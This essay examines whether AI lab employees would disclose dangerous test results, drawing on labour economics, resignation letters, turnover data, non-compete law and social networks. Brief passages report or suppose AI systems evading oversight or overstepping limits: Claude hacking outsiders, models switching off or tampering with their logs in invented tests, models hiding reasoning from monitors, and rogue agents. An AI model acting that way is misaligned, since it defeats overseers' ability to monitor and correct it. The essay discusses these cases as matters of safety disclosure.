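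When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he said that the people developing AI sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade is over. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Hubinger, who still leads alignment science there, replied that he and others at the company do worry about this. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, mentions "widespread concern" among Anthropic and OpenAI staff that their internal models may be unsafe to release. Yet the Axios newsletter that reported the end of OpenAI's team judged that most people at these companies "remain bullish" about steering the technology without great damage. These accounts can all be true, because someone can think AI is extremely dangerous and still trust their own lab to handle it, and that combination matters most for secrecy.

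### Why worried people gather at some labs

Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) presents an economic model of why people who share a mission tend to end up at the same employer. Each worker has a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker chooses an effort e, which equals the probability of success and lowers the worker's payoff by e²/2. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a fixed wage, plus a bonus b if the project succeeds.

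Success is worth π to the employer. It is also worth θ to the worker, apart from any money, and θ is larger when the worker shares the employer's mission. The worker chooses e to maximise:

e(b + θ) − e²/2

The best choice is e = b + θ, so workers who care about the project will work hard even for a small bonus. The employer anticipates this and sets the bonus to maximise its expected profit, (π − b)(b + θ). As long as θ is below π and the worker has no better offer elsewhere, the solution is:

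b = (π − θ)/2 and e = (π + θ)/2

Suppose success is worth 0.8 to the employer. A worker who doesn't care about the mission (θ = 0) gets a bonus of 0.4 and chooses an effort of 0.4. A worker who cares (θ = 0.4) gets a bonus of only 0.2 but chooses an effort of 0.6. The employer's expected profit, before the fixed wage, rises from 0.16 to 0.36. The committed worker is also better off, because the satisfaction of success more than makes up for the smaller bonus. Employers with a mission and workers who share it therefore prefer each other and tend to find each other.

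Anthropic's founders, including Amodei, left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese report on Zarkesh's letter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's legal purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". A job there will appeal more to people who already care about that goal.

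The model predicts only that committed workers need a smaller bonus than indifferent workers in the same job. Committed workers can still be highly paid, because competition for scarce workers raises pay for both kinds. Nearly all of Anthropic's employees are now millionaires, according to The Week. Such high pay makes it harder to tell the two kinds apart. An experienced engineer who takes a low salary at a charity probably believes in its work, but outsiders can't draw that conclusion about someone at Anthropic.

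### When the employer departs from the mission

If the employer in the example changes course and the committed worker no longer cares whether the project succeeds, θ falls from 0.4 to 0. At the old bonus of 0.2, the worker's effort drops from 0.6 to 0.2. The employer can get an effort of 0.4 by raising the bonus to 0.4, but its profit still falls from 0.36 to 0.16. To make up the loss, the new course would have to raise the value of success from 0.8 to 1.2. A lab that hires people for its mission therefore loses effort and profit when it abandons that mission, although a large enough commercial gain could make up for the loss.

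The worker can also leave for an employer whose mission still matches their own. This may be the outcome that most helps a lab keep later findings secret. People who leave take what they know with them, but they don't see the lab's next test result, and the colleagues who stay are on average less attached to the original mission. If about half of OpenAI's safety researchers did leave in 2024, the company lost many of the people most likely to recognise a serious finding and be troubled by it. The model doesn't include secrets, so its workers can slack off, ask for more money or quit, but they can't warn anyone.

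Labs have departed from principles they once stated. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic has also removed its commitment to pause development on its own under certain conditions. Yet Zarkesh writes that few people leave Anthropic.

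Staff may be staying for their shares, or they may not see these changes as departures from the lab's purpose, since a purpose as broad as the long-term benefit of humanity is compatible with many policies. If employees come to believe that staying ahead of other labs is a way to keep AI safe, θ stays high while the policies change, and the lab suffers no penalty.

### Why caring more can mean saying less

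Suppose an employee has found something alarming and thinks that disclosing it would do an amount of good D, because outsiders could respond to the danger. It might also do an amount of harm L, because a less careful rival could take the lead. Speaking would cost the employee c in money and career prospects. If s is how much weight the employee puts on the good of the world compared with their own interests, they will speak when:

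s(D − L) > c

If D = 5, L = 2 and c = 3, an employee with s = 0.5 compares 1.5 with 3 and stays quiet, while one with s = 2 compares 6 with 3 and speaks. This is the effect people hope for when they say safety-motivated staff will make secrecy difficult. But if both employees believe the harm, L, is 6, then s(D − L) is negative for both, and the more committed employee has the stronger reason to stay quiet. Even complete legal and financial protection, which would bring c down to zero, wouldn't change that.

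So a lab full of people who care about safety could leak a lot or very little, depending on what they think of its rivals and how much influence they expect to have. An employee who expects to prevent a lot of harm later, as long as managers still trust them, will count the loss of that trust as part of L. This calculation leaves out people who would disclose a danger simply because they think hiding it is wrong, and some whistleblowers probably reason that way.

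Many people at Anthropic seem to think L is large. According to The Week, a former employee told the *Washington Post* that many staff consider it "responsible" for the firm "to acquire more power" because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, which includes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei has conceded that Anthropic could have handled this and some other incidents on the list better, but he defends its strategy of staying at the frontier.

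This reason for silence is strongest when a finding would embarrass only one lab, for instance by showing that its safeguards are worse than it claims. Those are also the findings its management would most like to hide. The reason is weaker when a finding applies to every lab. If every lab's models sometimes switch off their logs, publishing that fact may slow all the labs down without changing which ones are ahead.

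### Zarkesh's letter

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and left about three months before he published his letter on November 26, 2026 (revised December 1). He still thinks that the company was founded on a sincere belief that people who understand the risks of AI should be the ones to build it, and that it selects altruistic staff. But he argues that someone who thinks Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. He was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might cause Anthropic to fall behind.

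He traces this through Anthropic's strategy. At first, he writes, the company wasn't sure it should work on making models more capable at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to favor progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. At each stage, staff who had accepted the previous position would have needed to accept only one more step.

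Zarkesh also argues that the belief is hard for staff to question. If Anthropic's case for pushing ahead depends on its rivals being less trustworthy, then staff who come to think better of those rivals will find their own work harder to defend. People who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work might be doing harm. Zarkesh himself found it "deeply unsettling", and says he didn't fully see his own motivated reasoning until he had left. According to IT之家, he described Anthropic's culture as a kind of hive mind while he still worked there, and he now thinks he was too prejudiced against OpenAI's Sam Altman. He urges his former colleagues to talk to more people outside the company.

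Zarkesh's letter is a warning about how fast labs build AI and why they don't cooperate. He reveals no risk finding and doesn't accuse anyone of hiding a test result. It is a fairly natural inference that reasoning which excuses a weaker safety policy could also excuse keeping quiet about a bad result. An employee might tell themselves that the public would overreact, or that a delay would let OpenAI take the lead.

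Zarkesh's account has weaknesses as evidence. He is one former employee out of thousands. He formed his present view over hundreds of conversations, many with staff at other labs, who naturally think better of those labs than Anthropic does. Quitting can also bias people by giving them a motive to believe they were right to quit. Even if Anthropic staff have a motive to distrust OpenAI, they could still be right to distrust it.

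One of his examples does show that a lab can voluntarily give up some secrecy. OpenAI had recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Zarkesh says that labs guard these figures extremely closely, and that OpenAI released them with no assurance that others would do the same. He admits that the figures are only a very rough guide to how much harm a model could do, and that OpenAI may have had competitive reasons for wanting labs to use them. But if labs trusted each other more, their staff would have less reason to think that every disclosure helps a less responsible lab.

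No current Anthropic employee seems to have publicly answered the letter. The nearest thing to a reply is Amodei's defence of the company's strategy, which he wrote to Calvin a month before the letter.

### The case for staying inside

Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a lab that shows it can build the technology responsibly puts pressure on the others to match it. He says he has learned repeatedly that this works much better when the lab setting the example is at the frontier. He points to sacrifices such as strict safeguards against biological weapons and support for SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular. On November 30 he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety. According to Denar.mk's *Anthropic и OpenАi повторно предупредуваат за ризиците од пребрзиот развој*, he argued that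 this is a significant delay when the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

Zarkesh doubts that Anthropic has been good for the world overall, but he gives it a great deal of credit for the delay and for letting in outside evaluators. The delay counts against a simple version of his argument, since a company that would never risk its lead wouldn't have delayed. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down by itself.

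Staff can do useful work at a lab that they couldn't do elsewhere. Sharma helped develop defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and put them into products. An outside researcher might have designed similar defences but couldn't have installed them. If people like him all resign, the lab will presumably replace them with people who worry less, and fewer staff will notice the next bad result. An employee who expects more serious findings in a year or two therefore has a reason to keep their access and reputation until then.

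Staff can also sometimes speak out without quitting. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger publicly called Coxon correct while staying at Anthropic. His seniority and continued employment there made him harder to dismiss than someone who had left. But he was giving a warning, and Anthropic might respond very differently to an employee who released a confidential test result.

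Formal power is a weaker reason for employees to stay. Anthropic's prospectus provides for a class of employee shares that carry votes only on limited matters. On general matters, a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that is supposed to protect the company's mission. But employees who disagree with the founders have much less power and mostly have to persuade them.

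The case for staying is a good argument against resigning in protest, but a less convincing one for keeping a serious finding quiet, partly because it can always justify waiting. There will always be a more capable model next year and a later decision that seems to matter more. Many of Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos put off debating whether to use the bomb until after the test, when it was nearly too late. An employee could guard against this by deciding in advance what kind of result they would not keep quiet about, and telling a few trusted colleagues.

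Employees' influence is also very hard to verify. Calvin's list includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents where Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later backed away from that letter. Its own researchers may have persuaded it to, which is what people who stay hope to do. But outside critics also objected, and the public record doesn't show whose objections changed the company's position.

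## Job moves between rival labs

A researcher who gives up on changing a lab from the inside can often get a job at a rival. They will remember what they learned about the first lab's models, so each move can bring a risk finding to a company that would benefit from its competitor's embarrassment. But the public hears about the finding only if the researcher or the new employer discloses it.

### How often people move, and where they go

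The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to estimate what share of each lab's recruits still worked there two years after joining. The recruits joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. People write their own profiles and sometimes leave out dates. SignalFire also had to count Meta as a whole because Meta's AI staff have no separate company page.

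Zeki Data, a British company, did a newer analysis using public information from August 2026 on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's figures for how many people each lab hired for every one who left. SignalFire calculated a similar ratio for engineers in 2025, which the news site OODAloop reported.

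| Company | Recruits still there after two years | Hires per departure, Zeki | Hires per departure, SignalFire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 2.68 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 | 1.17 (all of Google) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 2.18 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 | 2.07 |

Zeki's DeepMind figure is for the third quarter of 2026 and its others are for 2025. Even so, the two ratios for Anthropic are too far apart to describe the same thing. The firms probably counted different jobs, and public profiles can take months to show a departure. A growing lab can also have a high ratio while losing many people, so the retention figures are more useful here.

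Anthropic's 80% retention rate over two years means losing about 11% of recruits a year, and OpenAI's 67% means losing about 18%. The earlier estimate of the chance of a leak assumed 20% turnover, which is slightly above OpenAI's rate and nearly double Anthropic's. SignalFire (2026) no longer gives figures for individual labs, but it puts yearly attrition among engineers at large technology companies at about 9%. The comparison isn't exact, because recent recruits probably leave more often than established staff, but it gives little support to the idea that people at AI labs change jobs unusually often.

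Many researchers and engineers who leave an AI lab go to a direct competitor. Of those who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left within a day of each other, Shazeer for OpenAI and Jumper for Anthropic. But most people who join a lab don't come from a rival. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, the companies that Anthropic and OpenAI hire from most often are, apart from Google, mostly technology companies such as Meta, Stripe and Microsoft.

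Suppose 200 people at DeepMind know about a bad test result. If they leave at the rate SignalFire found, about 44 will be gone within two years. If those 44 choose new employers in the same proportions as the leavers in Zeki's data, about 11 will be at Anthropic, nine at Meta and six at OpenAI. At least one of the three labs would then very likely have an employee who knew. If only six people at DeepMind knew, one or two would leave on average, and they might not join a competitor.

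Moves between labs are also lopsided. In SignalFire's 2025 data, eight engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who went the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to one, again in Anthropic's favour. Part of the imbalance arose because Anthropic was then small and had few people to lose. If the pattern has lasted, Anthropic's staff know far more about hazards at OpenAI and DeepMind than those labs' staff know about hazards at Anthropic.

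### Non-competes in California and London

A non-compete agreement forbids someone who leaves a company from working for a competitor for a set time. Since 1872, California has refused to enforce nearly all such agreements with employees, so someone can leave OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday.

In 1999 the legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued that this rule helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies along Route 128, a highway outside Boston. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, so an engineer there might have to wait a year or two before joining a competitor, and by then much of their knowledge was out of date. An engineer in California could use that knowledge at once. Each company would have liked to hire its rivals' staff while stopping its own from leaving, but none could stop them, so knowledge spread and the whole region benefited. Gilson thought trade-secret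 law was a poor substitute for a non-compete because it is hard to prove what someone carried away in their head.

Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) tested part of this argument in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, using a monthly US government survey of whether people still worked for the same employer as a month earlier. Among college-educated men in the computer industry, those in Silicon Valley were more likely to have changed employers than those in computer clusters outside California, by about 0.8 percentage points a month, or roughly 40% of the average rate. Men in California's other computer clusters moved about as often as those in Silicon Valley, which suggests that the law mattered as well as the Valley's culture. But outside the computer industry, Californians changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere, so the law seems to let people move quickly in an industry that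 already gives them reasons to move.

Fallick and his colleagues measured job changes, not what people told their new employers. Gilson also had in mind knowledge that a new employer can profit from, such as how to make a better chip. A company can use such knowledge, or a risk finding, without telling the public.

DeepMind is headquartered in London, where non-competes can be enforced. Former employees told Business Insider that staff on important projects such as Gemini often had six-month non-competes and that senior researchers could have year-long ones, according to TechSpot. Some spend this time on garden leave, when DeepMind pays them in full but they can't start another job. One former employee quoted in TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* asked, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?"

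By the time someone who knows of a risk in a DeepMind model finishes a year of garden leave and joins a rival, DeepMind may have released the model, fixed the problem or replaced the model. During that year the person also depends on DeepMind for their salary, which gives them another reason not to annoy it.

This restriction may not last long. English courts enforce a non-compete only if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect interests such as confidential information, according to the law firm Goodwin Procter's *UK Non-Competes* (2026). In October 2026 the British government announced plans to restrict non-competes in every sector, with details due in early 2027. Goodwin Procter notes that courts have sometimes had good reason to allow them, because employees can find it hard to separate a company's secrets from their own experience. The same difficulty explains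 why so much knowledge spreads when non-competes are banned.

### What someone can take to a new lab

Even in California, people who change jobs can't legally share their former employer's trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A company can sue a former employee who takes one and a competitor that knowingly uses it. Sharing a secret from memory is also illegal, though much harder to prove than sharing a copy.

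It is less clear whether a bad test result is a trade secret. A rival could save months by knowing that a certain training method produces a model that deceives its testers, so a lab could argue that the result has commercial value. A result that only shows that the lab's safeguards are weak is less obviously useful to a rival. To sue over such a result, the lab would also have to describe it to a court, so the lab might choose not to sue. But a confidentiality agreement can cover a result that isn't a trade secret, so the employee would still be at risk.

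A recent case shows how hard it is to hold a lab liable for hiring someone who may have taken a competitor's documents. In September 2025 Elon Musk's lab xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of obtaining xAI's secrets, including source code, through former xAI employees it had hired. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and dismissed an amended version for good in June. South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports her finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI got a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to reveal confidential information, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed any.

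The person who moves has less protection than the lab that hires them. Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* notes that xAI sued a former employee a month before it sued OpenAI. The ruling in OpenAI's favour did not settle the case against the employee. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies increasingly use trade secret suits against former employees as well as competitors.

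Companies also watch people who leave. Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026 over alleged theft of secrets about devices, and OpenAI countersued in November. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* reports OpenAI's claim that Apple encouraged staff to work on their personal devices and accounts, then kept its access to them after the staff left. OpenAI says Apple used this access to read one man's private messages and that its suit depended on them. No court has ruled on these claims yet, but someone planning to take evidence of a hazard would be wise to assume that their employer might keep such access.

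People who change labs therefore rarely take documents or test data with them, or at least can't do so safely. They do take their skills and memories, which can be enough to reveal some hazards. Suppose an engineer at the invented lab saw that its model switched off its log in 40 of 1,000 tests, and then moved to a rival. She can't bring the test records, and quoting the figure would probably break her contract. But when her new team plans its tests, she can suggest checking whether their model tampers with its log, which any careful engineer might think of. If it does so in 30 of 1,000 tests, the new lab has its own finding and is free to publish it.

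This only works for hazards that different labs' models share. Her new team's tests could not reveal that the first lab had failed to report a break-in, or had released a model after its own testers objected. Those findings would embarrass the first lab's management most, and the public can learn of them only if someone discloses them directly.

Staff who change labs can share their impressions of how their old lab treats safety more easily than its data or test ideas. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. He wrote publicly that safety at OpenAI had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and he presumably told his new colleagues much more. But his public warning didn't include any test result or incident that OpenAI was hiding.

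### Whether a rival would publish it

A lab that learns of a hazard at a competitor has some reasons to make it public. Customers might switch to the lab's models, and a lab that presents itself as careful could cite the hazard as evidence that others are less careful. Some of its executives may also think the public should know. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models and published the results, some of them unflattering. But both labs had agreed to this beforehand, and outsiders could have run similar tests because the models were public.

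Publishing something a new hire had revealed would be much riskier. xAI lost its case over what a former engineer allegedly knew because it had not plausibly claimed that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. A lab that announced a competitor's unpublished test result would itself provide evidence that it had done so. It would also expose the employee who shared the result, and other people might then hesitate to join.

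The rival may also have the same problem, since labs train their models in broadly similar ways. If one lab's model hides its reasoning from monitors, the rival's may well do the same, and publicizing the finding would invite reporters and regulators to ask about the rival's own models. Labs that have hired from each other also know some of each other's secrets, so a lab that exposed a rival would have to expect the rival to expose it in return. Anthropic would have the least to fear from such retaliation if its staff still rarely leave for OpenAI or DeepMind.

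The asbestos industry is a discouraging precedent. Competing companies sponsored the Saranac Laboratory, so news of the tumours it found in mice could spread between them without anyone changing jobs. But all of these companies sold asbestos, and none of them told the public.

A lab that learns of a rival's finding from a new hire might act on it without publishing it. It could fix the problem in its own models, privately warn the rival, or mention the problem to an official without naming the source. Any of these might reduce the danger, but the public would never know about it. A lab is most likely to publish when it has reproduced the problem in its own model, can fix it, and believes its competitors can't yet. Readers of that paper would learn about the problem but not which lab found it first and kept it secret.

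### Leaving instead of speaking

The economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond to an organisation that is getting worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. He got the idea from Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad even though they were losing customers to trucks. The customers who would have complained loudest found it easier to switch, so the railway's managers heard little from them.

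The same thing can happen at a lab. A researcher who dislikes how managers handled a test result can spend months arguing with them or take a better-paid job at a rival lab. If they leave, the first lab loses a critic and the public knows no more than before. Most people who leave don't criticize the lab publicly, and outsiders can't tell which of them were worried about a risk.

DeepMind may be an example. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced tougher reviews and a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers, which made it harder to publish work exposing weaknesses in its products. Zeki's researchers think the new rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to scientists. If the people who most disliked the rules left, the remaining staff were probably more willing to accept them. But current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including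 large offers from competitors, low morale and shares in labs about to go public, so the rules may have played only a small part.

People may also speak more freely when they can easily leave. Managers pay more attention to a complaint from someone they need to keep, and a person with another job offer has less to fear from being fired. Hirschman thought loyalty mattered here because loyal members stay and argue for a while when they could leave. A lab with loyal, sought-after staff might therefore receive many internal complaints. That could lead it to fix problems sooner, but the public wouldn't learn about the problems from complaints made internally.

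Hirschman also wrote about cases where leaving doesn't get people away from the harm. A parent who moves a child to a private school still has to live in a town with bad public schools. In such cases, he argued, someone who cares can resign and then attack the organisation from outside. AI researchers who think their lab might cause a catastrophe are in this position, since it would affect them wherever they worked. This is a reason to expect more people to leave and publicly criticise AI labs than most other companies, as Leike, Coxon and Zarkesh did. But all three gave warnings, and their departures show only that people will criticise a lab after leaving it, which is less dangerous than disclosing its test results.

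Too little is recorded about job moves in the older industries to compare them closely with AI labs. Kenneth Smith stayed with Johns-Manville for at least 17 years, Garvey left Exxon for a university, and Hoffert already worked at a university. None of the three is known to have taken a finding to a competitor.

### Few places to work

Someone who wants to keep working on the most advanced models has few employers to choose from. Zeki tracked only ten companies, and 60% of the people who left DeepMind went to three of them. If those three refused to hire a leaker, that person would lose most of the market for their skills.

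Silicon Valley employers have limited workers' job choices before, even without non-competes. In 2010 the US Justice Department accused Apple, Google and four other companies of agreeing not to recruit each other's staff, and the companies settled. There is no public evidence of a similar agreement among AI labs to avoid people who have leaked. The labs may not need one, because each has secrets to protect and can decide separately that a known leaker is too risky to hire. OpenAI says in its countersuit that an employee who stayed only six months may have joined to steal documents for Apple, so OpenAI will probably look harder at new recruits' motives.

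How much this matters depends on what the person has done. Leike's criticism of OpenAI didn't stop Anthropic from hiring him, and it may have helped. Giving a confidential test record to a newspaper is different, because managers at any lab could worry that the person would leak their records too. It also depends on how well known the person is. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing AI, left to found a company that raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Someone who can raise that much money doesn't need a lab to overlook what they did, but a junior engineer who happens to be on duty when a safeguard fails probably does.

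## A small professional community across labs

People can also pass information between labs without changing jobs. Researchers at competing companies have often studied, worked or written papers together, and some are close friends. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, staff there and at OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed it in office messaging channels and encrypted chats, and at private dinners. A dozen employees described these conversations to the New York Times, whose story appears in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Employees could share a bad test result the same way, and hundreds of insiders could know about it before the public did, if the public ever found out.

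### Where the ties come from

The best data on ties between labs is about job moves. Most people who left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI presumably still have friends at DeepMind.

Other former lab staff work for organisations that check on the labs. Miles Brundage, once a policy researcher at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit in January 2026 to promote outside audits of AI models. At the same time, he published a paper with more than 30 co-authors, according to Fortune (2026). Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the British government's AI Security Institute.

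Some people meet before they have a job in the field, through training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. *Steven Adler*, a profile on the MATS website, describes a mentor who led tests for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI. Another MATS profile, *Joseph Kwon (Joe)*, describes a mentor who works at Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that develops standards for AI labs. A trainee could meet both of them and then join a lab. These two examples don't show how many lab staff came through MATS or stayed in touch afterwards.

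Joint papers leave a clearer record. In July 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the AI Security Institute and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper on whether people can catch bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. At least a dozen of them also signed the July 2026 letter on slowing AI development.

Staff from several labs post on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where they criticise one another's research. Newsday reported that several signers of the 2024 letter on the right to warn had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Stories about researchers from rival labs sharing houses around San Francisco are also common, but nobody seems to have measured how many do.

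### How news crosses from one lab to another

In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why people often hear useful news from someone they barely know. If Ann is a close friend of both Bob and Carla, she spends a lot of time with each, so Bob and Carla will probably meet. Close friendships therefore tend to form clusters in which everyone hears the same things. The only tie between two clusters is usually a weak one, such as a tie between old classmates, because a close friendship would soon have led to introductions and more ties. So news from outside a cluster mostly comes through acquaintances.

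Granovetter also interviewed people in a Boston suburb who had recently found a job through a contact. Of 54 people, 17% had been seeing the contact at least twice a week, 28% had seen them once a year or less, and the rest fell in between. This doesn't prove that an acquaintance is more useful than a friend, since most people have far more acquaintances. Sharing a secret test result is also riskier than mentioning a job opening, so an engineer who does it will probably choose someone they trust.

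AI lab staff may be unusual in having many close ties to people at other labs. Two people who sat next to each other at OpenAI for three years and now work for different labs can trust each other and still have different news to share.

### Candour inside, discretion outside

Another sociologist, James Coleman, argued in *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (1988) that a group can punish bad behavior more easily when its members all know one another. Suppose Ann cheats Bob. If Bob and Carla are strangers, Bob has to deal with Ann alone. If they know each other, they can agree that Ann behaved badly and both refuse to do business with her. Coleman gave the example of New York's wholesale diamond trade, where merchants let one another take away bags of stones to examine without any contract or insurance. The merchants lived in the same community, worshipped together and married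 into one another's families, and a thief would have lost those ties.

This kind of pressure can enforce almost any rule. In one group, researchers would lose their friends' respect for hiding a dangerous result, while in another they would stop getting invitations if they told a reporter what someone said at dinner. A group can also enforce both rules, so that its members speak openly to one another and say nothing to outsiders.

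AI researchers seem to have shared their fears with each other more freely than with the public. Connor Leahy, US director of ControlAI, which lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times that people had held back in public because they were afraid of seeming alarmist. TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* quotes Coxon's claim that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Leahy and Coxon both want the public to be more worried, but the reaction inside Anthropic supports their account. One employee wrote to colleagues that "Jacob took the group chat public" and called this a good thing. If others agree, the norm of keeping such concerns private may be weakening, at least for opinions.

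### How twelve people can share a secret

In an invented example, three labs each have a team of four. All teammates know one another, which makes 18 ties within the teams. One friendship connects lab A with lab B, and another connects lab B with lab C. One person at lab C also knows a reporter. Someone at lab A sees a bad test result, and everyone follows the rule of telling only people in the field.

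| Day | What happens | Insiders who know | Outsiders who know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person who saw the result tells three teammates at A | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | One of the four tells a friend at B | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | The friend tells three teammates | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | Someone at B tells a friend at C | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | The friend tells three teammates | 12 | 0 |

After five days the result is an open secret, but the reporter hasn't heard it. It spread between the labs through two friendships, without which only four people would know. If the person who knows the reporter has a 5% chance of breaking the rule, and nobody else looks for an outsider to tell, the chance of a leak is 5% even though twelve people know. If three of the twelve each knew a reporter and had the same chance of talking, it would be about 14%. In real life anyone can write to a newspaper, so a lack of contacts makes a leak less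 likely but can't prevent it.

The news also becomes less reliable as people pass it on. The last people to hear it at lab C get it fifth-hand, without the test record and perhaps with the wrong numbers.

OpenAI's restrictive exit terms were probably widely known among former staff before Vox reported them in May 2024. Whether serious risk findings spread this way is much less clear. WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), an NPR story, reported that independent researchers had discovered more incidents with rogue OpenAI agents and said that the company had known about them but kept quiet. Perhaps few employees knew about these incidents, or many knew and told only each other. Either way, the public heard a lot about the staff's general fears but learned about the incidents from outside researchers.

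### Pacing the Frontier

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, is the largest case so far of staff at rival labs acting together in public. The signers wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that progress. They didn't ask any lab to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

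Guidelight and another nonprofit, Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Nearly half of the first 1,134 signers worked at Anthropic, and the letter had 1,324 signatures by August 2 (Willison, 2026). Andrew Trask compared the signatures with LinkedIn employee counts and estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz repeats these figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, published in his newsletter thezvi, and adds that a much larger share of the best-known people signed. The DeepMind figure may be too high because some Google signers worked elsewhere in the company.

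The signers did not all agree. Danny Sawyer, a Google researcher, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the lab Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that labs may need to coordinate.

Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Suppose 500 people would each speak up if they were sure that 100 others would join them. They could all stay silent for years because none of them knows about the rest. A public list of names would show all of them at once who else is willing, whereas private chats only show people what their friends think. Google and OpenAI staff made a similar argument in a February 2026 letter about military uses of AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds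 of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they wrote that the government's attempt to divide the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

The July letter is weak evidence that staff would defy their employers, because the two labs with the most signers endorsed it. Anthropic said it supported the letter, and Amodei signed. OpenAI agreed that the world might eventually need to pace AI development, and Altman said the company had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The request also suited the labs, because a government could slow all of them together, while a private agreement to slow down might break antitrust law.

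Managers' endorsement of a staff letter can greatly change the share of signers who would defy them to reveal a danger. Suppose, in an invented example, that 5% of a lab's staff would do so, and a fifth of them sign the letter. If the managers endorse it and perhaps a tenth of everyone else signs too, only about one signer in ten would be willing to defy the managers. If the managers oppose it and just 1% of everyone else signs, about half of the signers would be.

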